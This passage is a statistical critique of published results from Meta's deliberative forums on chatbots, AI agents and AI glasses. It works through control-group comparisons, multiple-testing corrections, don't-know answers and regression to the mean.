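After the event, 64.5% of American participants opposed having no rules for public places and 67.9% supported letting people decide for themselves, so at least 32% did both. These views may be compatible, because the second proposal has people deciding "based on social norms and expectations", and participants may have thought of those norms as a kind of rule. Government rules for public places remained unpopular, with 38.9% support.

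The press release describes "a slight preference" among Indian participants for governments to decide in public. The final averages were 7.05 for governments and 6.91 for people deciding for themselves. With 261 participants, that difference is too small to show which option they preferred. Letting people decide had led by 0.89 points before the event, so the change is more informative than the final position.

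Indian participants also supported more of the four possible rule-makers the survey listed for public places than Americans did: individuals, companies, governments and the AI assistant. After the event, the average Indian participant supported about 2.5 of them and the average American 1.5. Indian participants may want several of them to share authority, or they may be more inclined to agree with any survey statement, which researchers call acquiescence. A rating of 7 could therefore mean different things in the two countries, so it's safer to compare the direction of the changes than the levels.

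### Today's glasses and tomorrow's

One guiding question in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* was how expectations of privacy will change as the devices spread. Participants rated several proposals twice, once for the present and once for a future in which many people wear AI glasses. After the event, Americans rated always-on capture at 2.35 for now and 2.43 for ten years from now, and Indians rated it at 4.40 and 4.77. Neither group expected to become much more relaxed about it. They could be wrong, since they were guessing how they would feel in a world they haven't lived in.

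The paired questions also provide a check on the answers. Before the event, Indian participants rated the AI assistant's right to decide in public at 6.19 for the present and 5.27 for the future. Afterwards, the ratings were 5.07 and 5.14. The drop in the present rating is one of the largest in the India report, but I would be wary of quoting it alone because the future rating barely moved.

The gap between the present and future ratings shrank in nine of the ten pairs of questions about public use (five pairs in each country). People may have thought more carefully the second time, or they may just have recognized the questions.

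Participants also came to see more value in the glasses for developing job skills. For hands-on jobs, the average rating rose from 5.15 to 5.65 in the United States and from 7.17 to 7.59 in India, and ratings for office jobs rose slightly more. Support for always-on capture fell at the same time, so a general shift for or against AI can't explain both results.

### Gaps in the glasses results

The press release reports a preference for culturally tailored wearables and broad support for agents that respond to emotional cues, but neither country report gives figures for these findings. Both closely match the lab's announcement about the 2024 forum. They may still be genuine, because the reports don't tabulate every survey question in full. For example, the US report gives results on willingness to share personal data only where city, suburban and rural participants differed. But without figures,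 it's better not to count the two findings as results about glasses.

The lab calls both samples representative, but 61.8% of the Indian participants were men, 44.9% had a university degree and only 17.6% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. The results therefore reflect the views of educated, urban Indians better than those of the population as a whole.

### Comparing the forums

| Forum | Conditions that participants favored | Published results |
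|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023 | Telling users, and letting them view and delete their history | Changes and final positions |
| Agents, 2024 | An active choice about memory, and notice when an agent responds to emotion | Mostly final positions |
| Agents, 2025 | Approving the final action, and asking users about their norms | Final positions |
| Glasses, 2025 | User control over processing and capture | Changes and final positions |

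Participants favored consent, user control and disclosure across nine countries and three kinds of product, which is decent evidence that people care about them. But the organizers wrote these conditions into the proposals, often by offering the same feature with and without a safeguard, so it isn't surprising that the versions with safeguards repeatedly got more support.

Many of the proposals also mention no inconvenience to the user. The proposal that AI glasses ask permission before capture did mention interrupting the user, and only 46.0% of Americans supported it after the event. The Collective Intelligence Project's respondents, however, were willing to accept a slower agent. How much inconvenience people will tolerate for control probably depends on the product and how often it would interrupt them.

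A difference between forums held in different years isn't necessarily a trend. American opposition to the undisclosed use of past conversations ended at 51.8% in 2023, and opposition to always-on glasses ended at 72.7% in 2025. Glasses also record bystanders, which alone could account for the difference, so these results don't show that Americans became more protective of their privacy.

The countries changed too, and none took part in all three years. Starting opinions can differ even within one country. American participants in 2025 were less positive about AI before their event than those in 2023 were. To measure a trend, the lab would have to put the same proposals to new samples in the same countries.

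The platform also differed slightly between the years. Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026, an error kept it from showing participants any of its messages encouraging them to speak, although the logs recorded the messages as shown. Both November 2025 forums fall within that period. The lab's reports on the glasses forum nevertheless list these messages among the things the platform did, so a reader comparing participation across the years could easily attribute an effect to messages that participants never saw.

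## Checking the change against a control group

Every change described so far is the participants' average after the event minus their average before it. That average would probably have changed even without the event, because between the two surveys people read news about AI, try chatbots at work and talk to friends. Taking the first survey can also change people's answers to the second, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. For example, someone who has never thought about chatbot memory may think about it for a few days after being asked, then answer differently the next time.

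The 2023 control group shows roughly how much these things matter. Chang and colleagues give its averages on 36 questions in each of four countries, which makes 144 changes. Of these, 13 are statistically significant, nearly twice as many as we would expect by chance. The largest was in the United States, where support for letting assistants give offensive responses fell by 0.58 points among the controls, compared with 0.14 among participants. Goyal and colleagues found that the spread of the controls' ratings also narrowed on 43 of 44 questions, even though the controls had no discussion.

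### Subtracting what happened anyway

The usual remedy is to subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. If P is the participants' average, C is the controls' average, and 1 and 2 are the first and second surveys, the difference in differences is

$$D = (P_2 - P_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

Take the US proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even without telling the user. Participants went from 5.11 to 4.15, and controls went from 5.14 to 4.77. With a third decimal place to avoid rounding errors, the changes are −0.965 and −0.368, so

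$$D = -0.965 - (-0.368) \approx -0.60$$

That leaves about 0.6 points of the 0.97-point fall to attribute to the event. The rest, nearly 40% of the fall, also occurred among people who did not take part.

The calculation assumes that, without the event, participants would have changed by the same amount as the controls. It doesn't assume that the two groups started at the same level, although on this proposal they nearly did. The best single estimate is about −0.6, but sampling error leaves a wide range around it. Chang and colleagues mark the result with two asterisks, meaning a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −1.0 to −0.2.

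The same subtraction for the other countries gives quite different results:

| Using past conversations without telling the user | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15*** |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49* |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60** |

German and American participants moved by similar amounts, but the German control group moved half as much without taking part, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. The event may still have had an effect in Germany, because subtracting one uncertain average from another combines their errors. In the United States, with 393 participants and 244 controls, the margin of error on the difference is about 60% wider than on the participants' change alone, if individual answers vary equally in both groups.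 Some real effects will therefore not reach statistical significance.

### When the controls do the moving

A positive difference in differences can result from a rise in participants' ratings or a fall in controls' ratings. One proposal would let people use a chatbot to help with their human relationships without the other person knowing. German participants' rating of it barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.04, while German controls' rating fell by 0.565, from 3.88 to 3.31. The difference in differences is therefore +0.451, and it is marked with an asterisk.

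Chang and colleagues treat the significant results as effects of taking part, but it is safer not to use the German result on covert help from AI as evidence of a change of mind. On their reading, the event made Germans almost half a point more favorable to the proposal, although the participants ended up slightly less favorable than they began. Perhaps opinion in Germany was becoming less favorable and the discussion limited the decline among participants. But the controls started 0.72 points above the participants (Germany had 13 significant starting gaps of this kind), and the two groups were closer together in the second survey. The controls may simply have come down from an unusually high first average. In Brazil, the same proposal has a significant result in the opposite direction, −0.73, and the participants there did move, by −0.45.

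The largest German effect has the same problem in a milder form. For chatbots taking their information primarily from the user's national organizations, the difference in differences is +1.01, with participants' ratings rising by 0.48 and the controls' falling by 0.53. In Spain, the effect of +0.90 for using past conversations if the user knows splits almost as evenly, into a rise of 0.49 among participants and a fall of 0.40 among controls. The largest Spanish effect, +0.99 for also letting users view and delete the history, is better to quote because participants' ratings rose by 0.83 and the controls' fell by only 0.16.

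### Thirty asterisks in 144 comparisons

For Brazil and the United States, the largest effect is the one on undisclosed use of past conversations. Counting everything in the 2023 table gives this picture:

| | Comparisons | Significant at 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 36 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 36 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Spain | 36 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| United States | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
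| All four | 144 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected by chance | 144 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Thirty is well above seven, so the event very likely changed some opinions. It is harder to tell which of the thirty are false alarms. Two can be dropped because they come from the question about how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot, whose published average wrongly includes the "don't know" answers. That leaves 28 of 140, only three of them in the United States.

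The American total is weak evidence even with the faulty question included. If the event had no effect and the 36 questions were independent, four or more would still get asterisks by chance about one time in ten. The questions overlap a good deal, so the chance of that many false positives is higher.

A Bonferroni correction deals with the problem by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 36 questions in one country, the threshold becomes 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. All four results with three asterisks remain significant: undisclosed memory in Brazil, national organizations in Germany, and the two proposals in Spain about memory that the user knows about. Results with one asterisk do not. A result with two asterisks, such as the American one on undisclosed memory, would remain significant only if its p-value were below about 0.0014, which the asterisks don't show.

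Correcting for all 144 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.00035. The Brazilian result and both Spanish ones probably still meet it, judging by the size at which other effects in those countries received an asterisk. The German one is borderline. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it is designed only to limit false positives to about 5% of the results it keeps. It would keep at least the four results with three asterisks, and almost certainly no more than the ten with two or three.

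These corrections treat each p-value separately and ignore that the countries are independent samples answering the same questions. On undisclosed memory, the difference in differences is negative in all four countries and significant in three. On letting users view and delete their history, it is positive in all four (0.33 to 0.99) and significant in three. Chance would rarely produce such agreement, so the American result on undisclosed memory is more credible than its p-value alone suggests. The evidence is weaker for an isolated significant result, such as the American rise of 0.55 for citing only peer-reviewed science and major press outlets.

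Excluding the faulty question, 52 of the before-and-after changes in participants' averages across the four countries were significant, but only 24 of those are still significant after subtracting the controls' changes. Another four changes are significant only after the subtraction, including the German result on covert help. Participants in every country became more opposed to humanlike chatbots that don't tell users what they are, but the change is significant relative to the controls only in Brazil. In Germany, support fell by 0.69 among participants and by 0.50 among controls. American participants' support for restricting entertaining chatbots to their purpose rose by 0.58, but subtracting the controls' change reduces this to 0.28, which is not significant.

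Some of the most quotable changes from 2023 have no control comparison. The table omits the general question of how humanlike chatbots should be, on which the Spanish share in favor rose by 16 points. Support for the nearest proposal, for humanlike chatbots whose users know they are talking to a chatbot, rose by 0.70 in Spain after subtracting the control group's change, so the Spanish shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Chang and colleagues also report that the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points "as a result of the deliberations", but they give no figure for the control group. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and some participants would surely have tried it anyway.

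### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

Subtracting the control group's change is reliable only to the extent that the two groups match. The polling firm YouGov recruited both from its online panels, which people join by choice. It interviewed around 4,000 people in each country and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. It then divided the third who said yes into a group to invite and a control group.

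| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the event | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Attended and answered again | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who answered again | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

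(The results tables count 244 American controls instead of 238, which makes no practical difference.)

Goyal and colleagues state that the assignment was random. Choosing the controls from interested people was also a good decision, because it removed one large difference between the groups. If everyone invited had attended and everyone had answered again, the only differences between the two groups would have come from chance and the event.

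Only 38.9% of those invited attended and completed the second survey, compared with 73.8% of the controls who answered again. People who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots probably differ from those who say they are interested and then don't come. They may follow AI news more closely or be more used to thinking questions over, and either could make their opinions change differently even without the event. The control group includes both kinds of people, so the published comparison is between people who came and a mixture of people who would have come and people who wouldn't. Random assignment doesn't correct for that difference. CDDRL's claim that the separate control groups "ensured" that the outcomes reflected the effects of deliberation is therefore too strong.

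The American result on undisclosed memory doesn't seem to depend heavily on who turned up. Because assignment was random, about 40% of the 389 people in the US control group, or 158, would have attended if invited. Suppose all of them answered the second survey, since they are the conscientious ones. They would then make up about two-thirds of the controls who answered. If they accounted for the group's entire fall of 0.37 and the others didn't change at all, their own average must have fallen by about 0.55. Subtracting that from the participants' fall leaves 0.41 for the event. If instead the would-be attenders didn't change, the event could have caused the participants' full fall of 0.97. The estimate of 0.6 is between these two figures. Worse cases are possible, for instance if the two kinds of controls moved in opposite directions, and smaller effects could easily disappear under the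 same assumptions.

### Comparing everyone who was invited

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem by comparing everyone invited, including those who never came, with everyone in the control group. Because invitations were assigned at random, the two groups are alike at the start in interest, conscientiousness and other unmeasured traits.

Comparing everyone invited with the controls dilutes the effect of attending, because most of the people invited didn't attend. If attending lowered American ratings by 0.6 points and an invitation alone did nothing, the average among everyone invited would fall by only 0.6 × 0.406 (the attendance rate), or about 0.24 points, relative to the controls. Researchers can estimate the effect on those who attended by dividing this difference by the attendance rate.

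The condition that an invitation alone has no effect may not quite hold here. Chang and colleagues mention that a significant number of participants tried chatbots after being invited, and some people who were invited but didn't take part may have done the same.

The 2023 data don't allow this analysis because YouGov sent the second survey to all the controls but only to the invitees who had attended. Second answers are therefore missing for about 2,400 invitees. Surveying them would have been cheap compared with running the event, and a future forum could do it without changing anything else. Some would not reply, just as a quarter of the controls dropped out, but the analysis would no longer depend on comparing people who gave up a weekend with people who had only agreed to answer questions.

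### What weighting can repair

YouGov weighted participants and controls separately so that each group matched the country's adult population by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. Weighting gives more influence to people from underrepresented groups. Among the Brazilian participants, 26 of 336, or 7.7%, had no more than primary education. In the comparison with the controls, their share is 21.7%, presumably because weighting made each of them count as nearly three people.

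The extra influence makes the averages less precise. A common approximation for the effective sample size, where w is each person's weight, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Based on the Brazilian education figures alone, this comes to about 260 people instead of 336. The weighting also didn't make the two Brazilian groups fully alike, since only 13.2% of the controls were in the lowest education category.

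A bigger limitation is that weights can correct only for characteristics that the polling firm measured and used. Giving more weight to 26 Brazilians with little schooling doesn't make them typical of Brazilians with little schooling, most of whom would not spend a weekend in video meetings about AI. Goyal and colleagues note that participants receive reasonable compensation, which should help a little by attracting some people who wouldn't come out of interest alone.

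The people who came may have been unusual. Before the event, between 59.5% and 64.2% of participants in each country had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. That looks high for a cross-section of adults in October 2023, and adjusting for age, gender and education might not bring it down to the national level.

Weighting alone doesn't justify Chang and colleagues' claim that their results are "therefore" generalizable to the population of each country. They also checked whether participants and controls had similar opinions at the start, and describe this as a check on "attitudinal representativeness". But both groups came from the third of respondents who wanted to take part, so agreement between them is weak evidence about the other two-thirds. It would be more informative to compare the participants with all 16,344 people interviewed, on any questions that everyone was asked in the first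 interview.

Generalizing a shift is also harder than generalizing an opinion. To say that 51.8% of Americans would oppose undisclosed memory after deliberating, we have to assume that people who declined the invitation would have reacted to the briefing and discussion as the volunteers did. Some might have paid less attention and changed their opinions less, while others might have changed them more because they had thought less about the issue beforehand. We don't know how their opinions would have changed, because they didn't take part.

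The evidence supports a narrower claim about people on an online panel who were willing to give up a weekend, adjusted to resemble the country in a few respects. They are still a much broader group than people who answer an open call for comments, and the firm approached them without regard to their opinions about AI. Self-selection would have to be severe to reverse the majority for a proposal with 80% support, but a small amount could reverse a majority of 51.8%.

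### The missing comparisons for 2024 and 2025

The 2024 forum on AI agents had 887 participants and a control group of 1,033 people. Chang and colleagues again say the control group's main purpose is to show that changes after deliberation result from the event. CDDRL adds that the two groups were balanced on demographics and on attitudes to AI. That balance at the start is reassuring, but neither summary gives the controls' second answers or a difference in differences. The reported changes, such as the growing agreement that AI agents make people more creative, therefore don't account for what else happened between the surveys.

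Neither the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab nor Meta mentions a control group in its summary of the industry-wide forum of November 2025. The lab offers a full briefing to anyone who contacts it.

The US forum on AI glasses had a control group, and its report has detailed before-and-after tables. In the report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab explains that the control group makes it possible "to isolate opinion changes" caused by the event, but compares the groups only at the start. They differed significantly then on two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses, which the controls opposed less strongly. The report doesn't compare how the two groups' opinions changed or give the number of controls. The published Indian results have the same gap. Inexperience doesn't explain it, since the lab compared results with control groups for a US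 poll on AI regulation in October 2025, according to its report *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

Until someone publishes the comparison, the 2023 controls can serve as a rough benchmark. None of their 144 averages moved by more than 0.58 points. Nine of the twelve significant American changes on glasses were larger than that. Five were clearly larger, including the rise of 1.30 for workplaces and schools setting their own rules and the fall of 0.76 for always-on capture. Passing time and repeated questions are unlikely to fully explain any of these five. The other four were between 0.60 and 0.65, so they could shrink to very little after subtracting a control group's change. AI glasses were also less familiar in 2025 than chatbots were in 2023, and people's answers about unfamiliar things tend to be less stable, so the glasses controls may well have moved more than the chatbot controls.

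## Checking for don't-knows, moderation and regression to the mean

A control group helps show how much of a shift the event caused, but the event can shift a percentage without changing the mind of anyone who already had an opinion. One proposal in the US forum on AI glasses was that the glasses should figure out what to capture but interrupt the user to ask permission first. The first two columns show the percentages reported by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, and the last two show them recalculated without the don't-knows.

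| | Before | After | Before, without don't-knows | After, without don't-knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 29.4% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 34.4% |
| In the middle | 14.4% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Support | 41.3% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 48.1% |
| Don't know | 14.9% | 4.4% | | |

Support rose by 4.7 points to 46%, opposition by 3.5 points and the middle by 2.3. Together these gains equal the 10.5-point fall in don't-knows. The average rating hardly changed, from 5.565 to 5.606 (p = 0.865). Although overall support rose, the share in favor fell very slightly among people who gave a rating.

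### Forming an opinion and changing one

Forming an opinion (going from "don't know" to 7) and changing one (going from 3 to 7) can both be good results of deliberation, but only the second means that someone was persuaded at the event to give up a view they held.

The event led people to give more ratings. Goyal and colleagues report that "no opinion" answers in the 2023 chatbot forum fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants, but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls. They take this as a sign that deliberation helps people form opinions. That is probably right for many participants, though some may have picked a number because they felt awkward about still having no opinion after a weekend on the subject.

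The don't-knows didn't always fall. When Chang and colleagues asked Brazilians whether all chatbots should be able to give offensive responses if users are informed, don't-knows rose from 4.8% to 7.1%. Perhaps the discussion made the question seem harder.

Leaving out the don't-knows makes some shifts much smaller and others only a little smaller:

| | All participants | Without don't-knows |
|---|---|---|
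| US opposition to undisclosed use of past conversations | 35.7% → 51.8% | 39.8% → 53.9% |
| US opposition to always-on glasses | 54.7% → 72.7% | 63.1% → 75.7% |
| US support for restricting entertaining chatbots to their purpose | 42.7% → 58.3% | 55.8% → 66.9% |
| US support for people deciding for themselves how to use glasses in public | 59.2% → 67.9% | 66.3% → 69.1% |
| German support for unpredictable, edgy chatbots for amusement | 42.3% → 47.7% | 52.4% → 50.4% |

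In the German case, support rose by 5.4 points among all participants but fell by 2 points among those who gave a rating. Most of the American shift on past conversations remains when only people who gave a rating are counted. The recalculated percentages still compare slightly different sets of people, so they serve only as a check on the published ones.

### How new answers can move an average

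When people who first answered "don't know" later give a rating, the average can change even if nobody else's rating does. Suppose 90 people give the same ratings in both surveys, averaging 5.0, and ten others answer "don't know" in the first survey and give ratings averaging 8 in the second. The overall average rises from 5.0 to 5.3. In the 2023 forum, a rise of that size was sometimes marked as statistically significant.

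A paired t-test avoids the problem because it excludes people who gave a number only once, but an independent t-test includes them. Chang and colleagues write that their asterisks come from "a paired or independent t-test" but don't say which they used for the proposals.

For the largest shifts, we can calculate the most that switches to and from "don't know" could explain. The American average on undisclosed use of past conversations fell from 5.11 to 4.15. Switches would have lowered it most if all 10.4% who first answered "don't know" then chose 0, and the 3.9% who answered "don't know" afterwards had all first chosen 10. Even in this implausible case, the average would have fallen only to about 4.36 if nobody else had changed their rating, so some people must have lowered theirs.

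The same calculation for always-on glasses takes the American average from 3.12 to 2.40, nearly the whole fall to 2.35. This doesn't make new answers a likely explanation, since the calculation assumes every one of them is a 0, but it shows that with 13.3% don't-knows, new answers could move the average a lot.

### Did the averages move toward the middle?

People use "moderation" for at least three things, and a forum can produce one without the others:

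- The group's average moves closer to 5.
- Individual participants move closer to 5.
- People with unusually high or low first answers give less unusual second answers, which can be regression to the mean.

The tables by Chang and colleagues are enough to test whether the averages moved closer to 5. The 52 significant changes divide like this:

| | Further from 5 | Closer to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 8 | 4 |
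| Germany | 9 | 4 |
| Spain | 12 | 0 |
| United States | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 9 |

Most of the averages became less moderate, with 43 moving further from 5 and 9 moving closer. The count is slightly biased toward that result, because almost any change to an average that starts very near 5 will move it further away. Five of the 43 started so close to 5 that a change of the same size in the opposite direction would also have moved them further from it. Without those five, the count is still 38 to 9.

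Subtracting the control group's changes leaves 24 significant changes, 20 of which still moved away from the middle. The US forum on glasses has no control-group comparison, but ten of its twelve significant changes on proposals also moved away from the middle.

Eight of the nine averages that moved closer to 5 started on the supportive side and fell. Several of these were for proposals that would give chatbots or their users more freedom. For example, support fell in Germany and the United States for letting users interact with chatbots however they like within the law.

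Moving further in the direction a group already leaned could be a sign of group polarization. The count can't show whether that happened, because it uses national averages and the discussions took place in groups of about ten.

### Did individuals move toward the middle?

An average can move away from 5 even when every person moves closer to it. Suppose five people start at 10 and five at 1, for an average of 5.5. Afterwards, the first five choose 8 and the others choose 4. Everyone is now closer to 5, but the average has risen to 6.

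What's missing from the count is the spread of the answers. One way to measure how far people are from the middle is to square each person's distance from 5 and take the average. This splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of } (x-5)^2 = \text{variance} + (\text{average rating} - 5)^2$$

People's average squared distance from the midpoint of 5 is the variance, which measures how far they are from their own group's average, plus the squared gap between that average and 5. For the American ratings of undisclosed memory, the squared gap grew from 0.01 to 0.72 as the average fell to 4.15. If the variance was 10 beforehand, it had to fall by more than about 7% for people to end up closer to the middle overall. Chang and colleagues publish neither the variances nor individual answers, so we can't tell whether it did. The share of participants in the middle doesn't help much either, because someone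 who moves from 0 to 3 is closer to 5 but still counts as opposed.

Goyal and colleagues give the variances for 44 questions, with the countries pooled. Across these questions, variance fell by a median of 9.3% among participants and 5.8% among controls. Participants' variance rose on four questions and fell by more than 10% on 20, compared with six for the controls. Hewitt and colleagues report a similar narrowing among the American participants, whose standard deviation (the square root of the variance) fell by about 0.13 points, without subtracting any change among controls.

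Participants moved somewhat closer to one another, but a good part of this convergence also occurred among people who only answered the survey twice. Convergence means moving toward 5 only when the group's average is near 5. The Spanish average on letting users view and delete their chat history ended at 8.15, so convergence there could just as well mean that the remaining skeptics joined the supporters.

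### How regression to the mean works

Part of any survey answer is accidental. Someone who chooses 10 may really be closer to an 8 but have just read an annoying story about the opposite case, or may have misread the question. The next time, that accident probably won't recur. If the average and the spread stay the same, the expected second answer is

$$\text{expected second answer} = m + r \times (\text{first answer} - m)$$

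where m is the group's average and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With an average of 6 and a correlation of 0.5, people who first chose 10 will average 8 the second time, and people who first chose 2 will average 4. Nobody has to have reconsidered anything.

Regression to the mean moves answers toward the group's average, not toward the middle of the scale. In this example, people who first chose 5 will average 5.5, which is slightly further from the middle.

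Regression to the mean doesn't move the average of the whole sample, because the distances above and below the average cancel out in the first survey and still cancel out after we multiply them all by 0.5. Regression doesn't shrink the spread either, because some people who first answered near the average will give a high or low answer the second time. The narrowing among the controls therefore needs another explanation, such as people thinking the question over after the first survey.

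Regression to the mean cannot explain most of the headline shifts. Nobody selected the American participants for having an unusual average on undisclosed memory, so regression would not make that average fall by almost a point.

Regression to the mean matters a great deal when someone selects a subgroup by its first answers. Suppose Meta reported that Americans who were strongly opposed to undisclosed memory had softened. With an average of 5.11 and a correlation of 0.45 between first and second answers, we would expect people who first chose 1 to average about 3.3 the second time, even without the event. A fair test would compare them with controls who also first chose 1.

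A correlation of 0.45 is roughly what the 2023 data imply. Goyal and colleagues measure regression by the correlation between a person's first answer and the change in their answer, with the sign reversed. This would be about 0.71 if people answered at random both times. The median was 0.526 for controls and 0.564 for participants. When the spread is the same in both surveys, the measure equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

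so these medians correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.36. Both are approximate, since the spread did narrow a little.

Goyal and colleagues treat the excess among participants as modest evidence that deliberation softens extreme opinions, but I think it is weaker than that. As the formula shows, anything that makes second answers less predictable from first answers raises the measure, including people genuinely changing their minds in all directions. In their figures for Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality, the measure was slightly higher for participants than for controls (0.591 against 0.582), but the participants' variance fell by less (4.0% against 6.8%). If participants with extreme opinions had really softened more than the controls, the participants' variance would normally have fallen by more. For 2023, the variance is the better evidence, and it points to a little extra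 convergence.

### Chatbot users and non-users

Chang and colleagues report that gaps between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't "generally narrowed" as both groups moved toward each other. If so, the discussion may have made up for some people's lack of experience.

Regression to the mean is not an obvious explanation here, because the groups are defined by their experience with chatbots and not by their ratings. Each group's answers regress toward that group's own average, which leaves the gap between groups unchanged. However, a gap that stands out in the first survey is often large partly by chance, so gaps chosen for discussion because they were large will tend to shrink.

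In the comparison of Spanish men and women, for example, Chang and colleagues note that wide gaps mostly narrowed while small gaps mostly grew, which is what regression to the mean predicts. Men were about 19 points more favorable than women to using chatbots in any way, including romantic relationships, and this gap shrank to 12 points. But the largest gap after the event was still 18.6 points, now on whether chatbots should be able to give offensive responses if users are informed. Tracking only the first gap would suggest that men and women converged, although their largest disagreement was about as large as before.

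Some gaps between American chatbot users and non-users were 20 to 30 points wide. With roughly 230 users and 160 non-users, gaps that large are unlikely to be mostly chance. But the reported narrowing was slight, and chance could easily account for a change of a few points.

The country descriptions also only partly match the summary. In Germany and the United States, users and non-users moved toward each other. In Brazil and Spain, where gaps narrowed, it was largely because non-users became more supportive. Gaps on offensive chatbots widened in Spain, and the widest gap in Brazil appeared only after the event, when non-users came to oppose offensive responses even for informed users.

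Don't-knows may explain some of the rest of the narrowing between users and non-users. The gaps are differences in the percentage in favor, and non-users probably answered "don't know" more often at first. As they formed opinions, their support could rise toward the users' level without anyone changing sides. Some non-users also tried a chatbot between the surveys, and it isn't clear which group they were counted in afterwards. There is no table of the gaps and no comparison with users and non-users in the control group, so I would not rely on the claim that the event brought the two groups' views closer.

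In the US glasses forum, participants appeared to converge or diverge depending on how they were grouped, so looking at only one such comparison can mislead. Average ratings differed significantly between city, suburban and rural participants on ten proposals before the event and two after it. Between education levels, the number rose from one to seven.

### The German starting gaps

Regression to the mean can also affect the comparison with a control group if the two groups start at different levels, as they did on 13 of the 36 German questions. Brazil had three such gaps, Spain two and the United States one. Five of the eight significant German effects are on questions with a starting gap, and in all five the participants' change relative to the controls was in the direction that would close the gap.

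How much of this could be regression? If a gap arose by chance when people were assigned to the groups, we would expect only a fraction r of it to remain in the second survey. The rest would appear in the difference in differences as a false effect of

$$(r - 1) \times \text{starting gap}$$

*Selection and parallel trends* (2022) uses an expression of this form to estimate the bias in a study of earnings in which the groups started far apart. The last column below applies the expression to the German results with a correlation of 0.45. A gap is the participants' average minus the controls' average.

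| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after | Difference in differences | Expected from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | +0.64 | +0.21 | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including romantic relationships | −1.06 | −0.45 | +0.60 | +0.58 |
| Covert help with human relationships | −0.72 | −0.27 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Give tradeoffs from the country where the chatbot was created | −0.35 | +0.16 | +0.51 | +0.19 |
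| Source information primarily from national organizations | −0.70 | +0.31 | +1.01 | +0.39 |

Regression could produce nearly all of the first three effects, but less than half of the last two.

This calculation assumes that the whole starting gap was due to chance, which is doubtful. Chance would produce about two significant gaps in 36 questions, but there were 13, which is a lot even though the questions overlap. The gap on romantic use has three asterisks. The gaps also form a pattern. German participants began warier than the controls about romantic use, covert help, undisclosed humanlike design and the use of online activity, and more favorable to scientific and global sources. This looks like self-selection, with somewhat more cautious people choosing to attend.

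A gap due to self-selection would mostly persist, because the same cautious people answer both surveys. Some German gaps did persist, such as those on the use of online activity (from 0.94 to 1.05) and on undisclosed humanlike design (from 0.77 to 0.95). Eight of the 13 gaps narrowed or reversed, four widened and one stayed the same. On average, they kept about 60% of their original size, counting a reversed gap as negative. If the event had no effect, we would expect them to keep about 45% if they were due purely to chance and 100% if they reflected fully stable differences. The most likely explanation is a mixture of chance and stable differences, possibly with some real effects of the event.

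The proposal on romantic use shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Participants' average support rose from 3.77 to 4.31, while the controls' average barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.76. That looks more like a real change than the result on covert help, where the controls moved. But opposition among participants stayed at about 50%. Support rose by 11.5 percentage points as don't-knows fell by 8.7 and middle answers by 3.2, so people who had previously said they didn't know probably contributed to the higher average. Average support for the same proposal also rose by about 0.4 points among the Spanish and Brazilian controls, who had no event. I wouldn't present this as evidence that deliberation made Germans more open to chatbot romance.

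The result on national organizations is less vulnerable to regression to the mean, since about 0.6 points of the effect would remain even if the whole starting gap was due to chance. Regression is even less of a concern for the three German effects without a significant starting gap. These are the effects on support for using emotional cues if the user knows, for consistent responses from informational chatbots, and for drawing on local organizations with a human rights condition.

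Selecting controls whose first answers match the participants' fixes the problem if the gap was due to chance, but it can backfire if the groups really differ. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) explains that when controls are chosen for unusual first scores, those scores tend to be unusual partly by accident, so later scores drift back toward the control group's own average and create a false difference.

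Adjusting for stable characteristics is less risky. In the earnings data in *Selection and parallel trends*, adjusting for age, schooling and similar characteristics cut the starting gap by about half. For the German data, the lab could add earlier chatbot use to the age, gender and education it already weights by. It could also publish each effect both as a difference in differences and as a comparison of people with the same first answers. An effect that appears in both doesn't depend on knowing what caused the starting gap.

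For the US glasses forum, chance is a more plausible source of the starting gaps, since there were only two. At the start, participants rated letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses lower than controls did, by 0.79 points for work and school and 0.76 points for private settings. If persistence is similar to that in the chatbot data, regression to the mean alone would give both proposals a positive difference in differences of about 0.4. If the lab publishes that comparison, a difference of this size would not be evidence that deliberation made Americans more willing to let the assistant decide.

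## Checking for effects of the briefing, the experts and the sponsor

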